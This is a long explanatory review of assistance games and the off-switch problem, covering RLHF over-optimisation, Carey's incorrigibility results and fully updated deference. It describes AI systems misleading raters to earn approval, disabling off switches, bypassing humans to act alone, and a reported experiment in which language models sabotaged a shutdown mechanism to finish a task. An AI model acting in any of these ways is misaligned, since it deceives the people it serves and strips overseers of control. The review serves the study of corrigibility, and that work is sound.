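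Both methods can handle uncertainty. As Shah pointed out, a reward learner can keep its whole distribution over rewards and plan cautiously, for the worst case or the fifth percentile. Caution doesn't help with the pie, though, because whichever filling the robot picks, the worst case is that Alice wanted a different one.

### Baking first and asking later

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the first restriction reduces the discounted reward. Suppose making the crust takes four steps, asking the question takes one, and filling and baking take two. Alice gets home after four steps. The right pie gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives 0, each filling is equally likely to be the right one, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

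| Plan | Steps until the pie is ready | Chance it is the right pie | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, ask, fill | 7 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Wait, ask, make the crust, fill | 11 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Make the crust, guess, fill | 6 | 1/3 | 0.18 |

A two-phase robot can follow only the second or third plan. It can't do any physical work in the first phase, so it has to either stand idle until Alice comes home or act without asking her.

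The second restriction can also change what the robot should do before it asks. Suppose it has enough butter for one crust, which can be plain or cheddar. A plain crust suits any filling. A cheddar crust makes an apple pie worth 1.2 but ruins the other two. Leaving out the discount, the expected rewards are:

| | Alice won't be able to answer | Alice will answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Plain crust | 0.33 | 1.00 |
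| Cheddar crust | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The robot should make the cheddar crust, on the chance that she wants apple, unless it expects an answer from her, in which case it should make the plain crust.

People often suggested a compromise to Shah and his colleagues in which the system alternates between learning and acting, perhaps ten steps at a time. They analysed this as "interactive reward learning" and concluded that it doesn't work, because learning and acting are still not integrated. In each acting phase, the robot plans as if its belief were final, so it makes the cheddar crust. When it learns in the next phase that Alice wants cherry, it has no butter left.

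### Asking only what matters

Both methods let the assistant ask questions, but they differ in when it can ask. Shah imagined a new household robot that asks its owner what time she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint the house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. The robot would learn something about $\theta$ from every answer.

Suppose ten matters like this each have a 5% chance of coming up. Knowing the answer adds 0.5 points if the matter comes up, and each question subtracts 0.2 points because it annoys Alice. Asking all ten questions at the start subtracts 2 points for an expected benefit of 0.25, a net loss of 1.75. Asking nothing scores 0. Asking about each matter only once it comes up has an expected score of $10 \times 0.05 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.15$.

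A sensible two-phase robot would skip these questions because it can work out that they aren't worth asking. A robot would ask them only if it chose questions by how much they reveal about $\theta$, without considering how it would use the answers. But even the sensible robot can't gain the 0.15, because it can no longer ask questions by the time it sees the Martians.

### Learning from ordinary actions

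The robot may be able to help Alice without asking her any questions. In another of Shah's examples, it is putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher when it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A robot that learns the reward first could watch her bake from start to finish but help only the next time, because in the two-phase method the human and the assistant never work at the same time.

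Fern and colleagues had already tested this kind of help on 12 computer science graduate students. In one game, players crossed a grid to collect wood, food or gold, opening a door at every step, while an assistant guessed the goal from their moves and opened doors for them. The assistant saved them about 55% of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%, because the player always had to open the first door.

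In their kitchen game, the same students cooked from eight recipes while an assistant fetched, mixed and heated ingredients. One version of the assistant acted readily while the recipe was still in doubt and saved 64% of the user's actions. The other waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest and saved 54%. Both versions kept learning as the user worked, so the gap of 9.9 percentage points reflects the effect of waiting to be sure, not the effect of the two-phase method. The gap is also smaller than either margin of error (15 and 10 points).

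Fern and colleagues' folder experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. An existing program predicted once which folder a user wanted and ignored her later actions, while their assistant revised its suggestions after every click. On 810 real requests to open or save a file, with a simulated user doing the clicking, revising cut the average from 1.32 clicks to 1.23 when both methods considered every folder. Windows' default suggestion needed 2.6 clicks, so most of the reduction from that default came from a good first guess.

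### The cost of planning to learn

Shah said the drawback of assistance is that it is hard to compute, because an optimal assistant has to solve a POMDP that covers every reward function Alice might have. He said the paper dealt with what an optimal agent would do and whether people would want that, but not how to build one. He still thought AI systems should reason this way, but he did not plan to work on algorithms for it himself because he expected other work to matter more.

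Fern and colleagues used a short cut. It scores each action by

$$H(s, a^R) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a^R),$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the value of taking the action now and then acting optimally for a known $\theta$. This amounts to assuming that all doubt will disappear after the next step, whereas a two-phase robot assumes that it never will. The short cut picks the plain crust, which it scores at 1 against 0.4 for the cheddar one. But it would never pay to ask Alice a question, because it expects to find out her answer anyway.

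They also tried searching a few steps ahead for what the assistant might learn, using simulated users. In the door game, the deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, searching ahead made no significant difference. The simulated users behaved exactly as the search assumed, so these results probably overstate its benefit.

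That is weak support for elaborate planning, although planning had little opportunity to help in either game. The assistants couldn't ask questions, and Fern and colleagues had barred the kitchen assistant from pouring ingredients because pouring couldn't be undone. Planning for later feedback matters more when an early action can spoil a later one, as with the cheddar crust.

### Rewarding approval and rewarding outcomes

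RLHF resembles the two-phase method during training, because developers fit the reward model before they train a system on it. Shah distinguished this from how the system behaves afterwards. Human feedback could in principle train a robot that makes the crust first and asks about the filling later. The main objection to RLHF is separate and concerns what the training rewards.

Suppose Alice always wants cherry pie, which is worth 1 to her, but on 40% of evenings there are no cherries. On those evenings, the robot can tell her and bake an apple pie, which is worth 0.5, or it can dye the apples red and bake a pie that is worth 0. She rates the pie when she sees it, before she tastes it.

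| When there are no cherries | Average rating on sight | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her and bake apple | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dye the apples | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Training on her ratings favours the dye. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the general pattern over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while the quality that users care about peaks and then falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which memorises its examples, the model does get better at earning high ratings, but the ratings no longer track what people want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* cites two sets of experiments, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

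In an assistance game, Alice's smile is evidence about $\theta$ and earns the robot nothing by itself. If the robot knows that red apples would fool her, it also knows that she would smile whether or not she likes dyed apples. Her smile therefore doesn't change its belief, and the pie is still worth 0. This holds only if the robot's model of Alice is accurate. A robot that assumed Alice always knows what is in her pie would take the smile as a sign that she likes dyed apples, and would dye them again.

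Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward. This is true of the mathematical game and of their Minecraft simulator, where the program stores the blueprint of the house and can score every block against it. But there is no stored blueprint of what Alice wants, so once the robot is in her kitchen, it receives no true reward and relies on habits it learned from a simulated Alice.

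For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose writing a large set of task descriptions, having one model play a user with a given task, and having another judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant completed it. Fooling the simulated user wouldn't earn a reward, because the judge can read the task description, but fooling the judge still would. They claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception", which seems right, since a judge that can see the goal is harder to fool than a user who sees only the answer. They also propose scoring programming help with tests that the user can't see, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user missed, but only if the tests cover them.

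Nobody has yet measured this difference in incentives in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with ones trained by imitation but not with full RLHF, partly because a rater would find it hard to judge whether a single step left was better than a step up.

Better-timed feedback can fix part of the problem without an assistance game. *RLHS* (2025) uses a learned model of the world to simulate what happens after each response, and evaluators see the simulated outcome before they give feedback. In the kitchen, Alice would rate the pie after tasting it, and the dyed apples would get 0. The method did better than training on feedback without hindsight. It still rewards approval, so it can't correct for harms that are missing from the simulation or that an evaluator wouldn't notice even afterwards.

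### Repeating RLHF

Defenders of RLHF can reply that developers repeatedly collect judgements on the latest model, refit the reward model and train again, so learning and acting alternate for as long as the product exists. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* says in passing that RLHF "can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games".

Repeating the process helps with mistakes that people notice and can undo. If enough users complain about dyed apples, the next round can penalise dyeing. But this is the alternating scheme that Shah and colleagues rejected. Within each round, training treats the current reward model as final, so the robot has no reason to choose the plain crust in anticipation of better information. The judgements also come largely from paid raters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that their preferences may differ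 from what users want. Another round of ratings might teach the robot that most people like apple pie, but the robot would still have to ask Alice what she wants.

A stronger version of the reply relies on Shah's distinction between training and behaviour. Raters could judge whole conversations after seeing how they turned out, and rate a model highly for asking a useful question early. The model could then learn about each user while helping her, even though $\theta$ was never part of its training.

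## The off-switch game: when uncertainty about reward makes an assistant defer

The kitchen robot leaves the filling until last because Alice will be home in time to choose it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to the bigger question of whether the robot should carry on at all. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The paper examines when a machine that is unsure of the goal would leave the switch alone.

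### The game and the proof

The assistant has one action in mind, such as booking Alice a holiday. Alice knows how much the booking is worth to her, $U$, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for Alice to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

| Assistant | Alice would allow it | Alice would switch it off |
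|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Waits | $U$ | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

If Alice is rational, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. Averaging over the assistant's belief gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

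The right-hand side is the most the assistant can expect without consulting her, so waiting is never worse than the other two options. The difference between the two sides is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

The first term is the benefit the assistant would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. If it thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, both terms are above zero and waiting is strictly best. The gain from waiting is again the value of information, since the assistant learns the sign of $U$ from Alice's decision.

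Suppose the holiday is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of $6 - 4 = 2$. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because Alice approves the good holiday and stops the bad one. The incentive to wait is therefore 4.

An assistant that is certain $U$ is +10 gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by waiting. It is indifferent if Alice never makes a mistake, and otherwise it prefers to act.

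The result also requires Alice's choice to depend on $U$. If lightning might strike the assistant while it waits, regardless of whether the holiday is a good one, then waiting gives the assistant some chance of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and some chance of 0, which can't be better than the larger of the two.

### Human error

Now suppose Alice makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$. Waiting is worth

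$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 10 \times \varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon,$$

which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Above that error rate the assistant stops deferring. More generally, if it believes the holiday is good with probability $p \ge 0.5$, it should wait only if $\varepsilon < 1-p$. In other words, it defers when Alice is less likely to be wrong than it is. An assistant that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Even with a perfect Alice, its gain from waiting is only 0.1 points, so a small penalty for interrupting her would be enough to make it act.

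*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also treats the human's rationality as random. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call it unrealistic that its irrational human always picks the worse option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a Boltzmann-rational human, who allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$ and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With $\beta = 0.1$, Alice errs about the holiday 27% of the time, and the assistant waits. With stakes of +1 and −1, she would err 47.5% of the time, and the assistant would act without her.

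They then proved that if the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The second term is the expected loss from overruling if it were independent of $U$. The first term multiplies the assistant's uncertainty by $\pi'$, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to $U$. The theorem guarantees that the incentive to defer is positive, but it may be too small to matter. For a rational human and a mean of 2, the incentive is about 3.1 when $\sigma = 10$ but only 0.008 when $\sigma = 1$.

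An assistant is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. They also warned designers against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The extra uncertainty strengthens the machine's incentive to defer, but it also leads to worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

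In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off over many rounds. In each round a human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. They measured obedience, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying. If the robot's model is right and it acts on its mean estimate of $\theta$, its expected autonomy advantage is never negative. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise its obedience declines as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. The less rational the human is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

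### Errors in the assistant's own model

All of this assumes the assistant's beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer getting one sign wrong can remove the assistant's incentive to defer.

In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. One system in ten has a faulty reward function, $2 + 52\theta$, which values the risky action at 2 or 54, so the system takes that action whatever the human says. In 5% of games the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

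Adding an off switch before the harm occurs makes no difference. The faulty system assigns carrying on a value of at least 2 whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. By its estimate, no value of $\theta$ could make shutting down the better choice, so an instruction to shut down gives it no information and it attributes the instruction to human error.

Carey tried several repairs:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
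| The system must shut down when told to | The human asks for the safe action, then shuts down any system that ignores her, for an average of 0.9 |
| The same, but the system can avoid reaching the switch | The faulty system avoids it, and the average is negative again |
| A large reward for shutting down | Working systems shut down too, and the average is 0 |
| Shutting down pays whatever the system expects from continuing | Works if avoiding the switch costs a little, and fails if it pays a little |

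The last design is a simple version of utility indifference, an earlier proposal for making machines neutral about their off switches. Carey thought a small gain from avoiding the switch was as plausible as a small cost, since the machine might find another use for the hardware.

Milli and colleagues had found a milder form of the same problem. Their robots describe actions by numerical features, and a robot whose model lacks a feature the human cares about obeys less than it should. For example, a cleaning robot may model dust but not noise. If Alice has told it to vacuum on twenty quiet afternoons, it may treat "stop" during her nap as a mistake. Such a robot can earn less reward than one that simply obeys. Irrelevant extra features make a robot more obedient, and it still eventually learns what the human wants, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too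 few.

A small example also shows how a robot can be unable to follow a particular order. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and reward is a weighted sum of the features. No choice of weights makes the middle action strictly best. If that action is to do nothing, the robot will never judge "do nothing" to be a sensible order.

In one test for missing features, the robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it finds the $\theta$ that makes the order most likely, ignoring its prior, and checks whether it would have obeyed based on that $\theta$. A robot with the right features would obey almost every time. If the robot would often have refused, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying from then on. In simulations with features missing, robots that used the test did better than robots that didn't. When the model was right, the test did not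 hurt performance in the long run.

Carey replied that the test itself depends on working code. Suppose a bug makes a robot treat two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. The robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then always performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

Carey accepted that some part of a machine has to work for its off switch to work, but wanted that part to be small. The off-switch theorem requires the prior, the reward function and the human model to be right. Carey wanted a shutdown module that was simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the machine was badly wrong, and that the machine would have no incentive to remove. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so the criticism is of relying on uncertainty alone.

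A correct model of the human isn't always enough to make an assistant correctable, either. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, the literal assistant correctly models a human who doesn't teach, but someone who wants the wide shape still can't correct it.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the off-switch game is limited because the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$. If the assistant had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

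In the holiday example, suppose the assistant can discover $U$ by some other means that reduces its reward by $c$ points. It would then get $6 - c$, compared with $6 - 10\varepsilon$ from waiting, so it prefers to bypass Alice whenever $c < 10\varepsilon$. If she errs 10% of the time, it prefers to bypass her whenever $c$ is below 1 point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this into the problem of fully updated deference. The essay *updated deference* grants that an uncertain AI may at first prefer to let people shut it down. Suppose it has three equally likely theories of what people want. Pursuing the right one is worth 1 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, while people left to themselves would achieve 0.6. Guessing is worth about 0.33, so the AI should prefer being switched off to guessing. But it can also stay on, study people until it knows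 which theory is right, and then pursue that one, which is worth almost 1 if studying them takes few resources.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer by watching people doesn't block the option, because the AI's reason to defer was that people's actions reflect the right answer, which also makes them evidence about it. Doubt that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either, because the AI will average over it. This includes doubt between rewards that fit the same behaviour, a problem the first neural assistants also had. The essay adds that a capable AI can foresee that it will eventually want to act without supervision, and so has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

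If the AI ends up with the right $\theta$, this does no harm, since nobody needs to stop it. The danger is that its learning rule leads it to a wrong one. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to keep people around only until somebody tells it that the colour is red. It was unsure about the colour, but never about whether anyone wanted paperclips. As in Carey's game, the mistake is in something the assistant isn't unsure about.

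The same article reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell rejected the charge that learning human values only moves the problem up a level. He said that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, an algorithm with a proof that it works is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably far simpler than the values themselves, but replied that this doesn't help with shutdown. He argued that for an AI that can extract the information from people and then act on it, "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down." Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off for the reasons in the original paper, because it starts from a weak prior and its beliefs converge only gradually.

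"Never" is too strong. In the holiday example, waiting is better whenever finding out by other means loses more reward than Alice's mistakes do, and asking her will often be the way to find out that loses the least. But the loss from finding out by other means, $c$, should fall as machines get better at predicting people, so the most capable machines should have the weakest incentive to defer. Gradual convergence doesn't help if the machine's beliefs are converging on the wrong answer.

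*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers another defence. A request to shut down is a credible sign of what someone wants, and an agent that cares about human preferences will probably care whether it has evaded an order that expresses them. An assistance game can include a preference for being obeyed, because the shared reward can depend on both players' actions. If Alice loses 15 points whenever the assistant overrides her, then even an assistant that knows the holiday is worth +10 should stop when she tells it to. However, the designer has to include the possibility that people value being obeyed, and an AI that is badly wrong about human preferences may be wrong about this preference too.

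### Private information

The original game also assumes that Alice knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption but kept the shared reward, the rational human, the single round and the free feedback. They found that the assistant sometimes does best by not asking.

In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which she knows and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained some code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. It can tell which, but she can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these rewards:

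| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth $(3-5)/2 = -1$ on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it is worth $(-1+5)/2 = 2$, so she says yes. The average payoff over all four cases is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on both versions, for payoffs of +3 and −1. When the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she stops it on version 1.0, for 0, and allows it on 2.0, for +5. The average payoff is $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$, and no other pair of policies does as well. Acting without her is worthwhile because a mistake with legacy code loses only 1 point, and because knowing when the code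 is modern lets her make the right decision about it.

Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows. The original game is a special case. If the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always defers, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the whole number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but to reach it the assistant has to run one of the two kinds of code without asking.

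Communication can also increase or reduce deference. In the file game, if the assistant could say "legacy" or "modern", the human could make every decision herself and the pair would average 2. But deference may fall if the assistant's messages can't convey everything it knows. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing one extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

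The human in these games is better off on average when the assistant goes ahead without her, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. They answer that a reward function may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case maximising it may not be worth the loss of control. They leave open how often games like theirs arise in real life.

### Putting obedience first

By 2025 the problem had appeared in experiments. Benavoli and colleagues describe one in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. Nobody had trained the models as assistance-game players, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem, but it shows why some researchers want deference that doesn't depend on what a system believes about reward.

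Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the assistant five separate utilities in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Deference scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The assistant maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights that satisfy, among other conditions,

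$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5,$$

where $B$ is the largest size the task reward can have. The left side is what the assistant loses on deference by acting alone. The right side is the most it could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined. It therefore always waits, however sure it is about $U$ and whatever it knows that the human doesn't.

In the file game, this lowers the average from 7/4 to 1 if the assistant can't speak. But Nayebi's assistant can send messages, and because it still gives the task some weight, it has a reason to tell her which code it has. She can then raise the average to 2.

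The rule is less attractive when the human is unreliable. If Alice errs half the time in the holiday example, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, but this assistant still waits. The self-driving car would also wait for the toddler's decision. Nayebi proved that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent. His guarantee of benefit also assumes that the human always switches the assistant off when her information favours doing so, and that switching off is itself harmless on average.

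Nayebi also extended the guarantee to many rounds and to utilities that the system learns imperfectly, with a limit on the probability of a violation. The design comes closer than the off-switch game to what Carey asked for because its top-priority score is much easier to check than a prior over everything Alice might want. The score depends only on which action the assistant takes. A sign error in it would still be disastrous, but the score needs much less code, so there are fewer places to make one.

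Benavoli and colleagues keep the uncertainty but have the human first send the assistant her preferences, from which it learns her utility. A rational human can always keep control, but they prove that a human with limited rationality can do so only if the assistant represents its uncertainty about her utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result and warns against building assistants on models that ignore uncertainty.

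Their second point is that people can't always rank two options. Alice may be unable to compare a quiet week by the sea with a week in Rome. If the assistant makes her choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes everyone has a complete ranking will interpret the reversal as irrationality. In the holiday example, it would stop deferring once it put her error rate above 40%. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want assistants to allow for incomplete preferences and accept "I can't compare these" as an answer. This also applies to RLHF, because raters usually have to choose one of two responses.

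For shutdown itself, they make obeying the instruction outweigh any finite amount of task reward. They call such utilities non-Archimedean because no multiple of the smaller value reaches the larger one. The preference must also depend on what the human has just said, so that shutdown is better after "shut down" and worse after "don't". They concede that this is hard to learn from preference data, so a designer would probably have to build the priority in, as Nayebi does.

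### Russell's position in October 2026

Russell has become more doubtful that a machine could ever finish learning what people want. He gave his views in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* in October 2026, saying, "I think it's about time." A week earlier, tests showing deception and other misalignment had led OpenAI to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra.

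According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, Russell said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and leave it to run by itself.

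This fits Russell's earlier principle that the machine should start out uncertain, and if perfect alignment is impossible, it should also stay uncertain. That partly answers the problem of fully updated deference, since a machine that always has more to learn always has some reason to defer. But the reason can be very weak, as it was for the assistant that was 99% sure, and a machine with a faulty model may be certain when it shouldn't be. Russell also wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, a policy that doesn't rely on the machine's incentives.

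## The first neural assistants: a gridworld helper and a bandit adviser

Even Malik and colleagues' fast planner needed a list of every recipe the human might have in mind. In 2019, two groups trained neural networks on simulated play instead. A group at Google trained both players together, which amounts to searching for an optimal policy pair. The other group, mostly at Berkeley, fixed the human's behaviour first and trained only the assistant, which gives a best response to that behaviour.

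### Two networks and one hidden task

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) places two players on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. Collecting an object of the target kind earns both players +1, and collecting one of the other kind earns both −1. The players move simultaneously, and an episode lasts ten steps. A network called the principal stands in for the human and, unlike the assistant, sees which kind is the target.

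Each player is a recurrent network that learns by Q-learning. For each possible move, the network estimates $Q$, the discounted reward the pair will earn from then on if the player makes that move. The estimate depends on what the player currently observes, $o$, and on its memory of the episode, $h$. After an episode, the training algorithm compares each estimate with a target,

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(o_{t+1}, a, h_{t+1}),$$

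which adds the reward that arrived to the network's own estimate for the best next move. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. Each player takes the move with the highest $Q$, except that in training it moves at random 5% of the time.

Every episode has a new layout and a newly drawn target. The assistant's weights stay fixed during the episode, its memory starts empty, and the reward is not one of its inputs, so it has to infer the target from the principal's movements within the ten steps. Because the two share a reward, training encourages the principal to move informatively and the assistant to interpret those movements well.

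Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs and tested them on 100 new tasks. In a second version of the game, every move by the principal subtracts 0.4 points. The average rewards were:

| Players | No penalty: total | From principal | From assistant | With penalty: total | From principal | From assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, and assistant that sees the target | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
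| Principal and trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Principal, and assistant without memory | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |

Without the penalty, the trained assistant closed two thirds of the gap between the principal playing alone and playing with a partner that already knew the target. With the penalty, it closed 86% of the gap and did almost all the collecting. Memory mattered in both versions. In the first, the assistant without memory moved 80% of the time but never collected anything.

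In the second version, the assistant could also learn from the principal standing still. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), by the same authors, shows this more clearly in a row of five squares, where 20 objects appear one after another and each move by the principal subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The principal collects the first object if it is good and stays put if it is bad, in which case the helper infers that the other kind must be good. With the helper, the principal averaged 4 moves per episode instead of 29, and the reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of a possible 10. The principal waited for the helper to cross the grid and fetch a good object even when the principal was right beside it.

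### Questions, answers and ten human players

In another experiment, Woodward and colleagues let each player see only the squares next to it. The assistant learned to walk alongside the principal until the principal took an object or passed one by, and then to go off and collect the right kind of object by itself.

A further experiment used a tiny L-shaped grid with one object. In half the tasks the assistant could see whether the object was good, so the principal, who lost 0.1 points per move, had little reason to volunteer the information. An assistant that didn't know moved into the principal's view. The principal then walked until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it if the object was good or stopped if it was bad. Woodward and colleagues describe the assistant's move as a question and the principal's response as an answer. The assistant gave up reward for information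 only when it needed the information, which is consistent with the value-of-information calculation.

| Experiment | Total | From principal | From assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the principal | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Question and answer | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

If good and bad objects were equally common, the assistant could have earned at most 0.5 in the second game. The principal's −0.1 came from walking over to answer.

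In the last experiment, the players saw the grid as colour images and collected lemons or plums. Training became unstable, partly because each network had to predict a shared reward without seeing the other player's move. Woodward and colleagues added an estimate of how good the situation was, which the two players shared only during training, so that each network only had to compare its own moves. The share of training runs that failed fell only from 75% to 64%.

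Ten people who didn't know the research then took the principal's place. Each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone, after practising both. They were told that the assistant would have to learn the right fruit from them.

| Players | Total | From principal or person | From assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
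| Trained network alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

The assistant raised people's scores by 0.4 points, or about 11%, a statistically significant improvement. In 12% of games, though, it misread the person and collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average rises to 4.7, as high as when the assistant played with the network it had trained with. The two averages imply that the misread games scored roughly half a point each, far below the 3.8 that people averaged without an assistant.

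### Private codes

Woodward and colleagues blame the misreadings on co-adaptation. The two networks had adapted to each other, and people don't move quite as the principal does. In an extreme case, co-adaptation could produce the kitchen example's reversed code, in which opening the coffee grinder means tea, because joint training rewards that code as long as both networks use it.

They found traces of such codes in their own results. In the experiment with restricted views, each trained pair always set off in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. In the question game, an assistant that already knew the object was bad still moved into the principal's view late in the episode, and the principal ignored it. The principal treated this move as a question only when it came at the right time, and no human player would guess that rule.

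*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two networks that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and always score 1. When a network is paired with a stranger from another training run, the two may have settled on different 1-point levers, so they score only 1/9, or 0.11, on average. The 0.9 lever would be a better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out, but networks trained together in the standard way never choose it.

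Hu and colleagues' remedy was to randomly relabel one player's states and actions during training, using only relabellings $\phi$ that leave the game unchanged, and to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Under this method, a code that depends on which of nine identical levers comes first earns little reward even in training, so the networks learn to pull the 0.9 lever. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained this way did better with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

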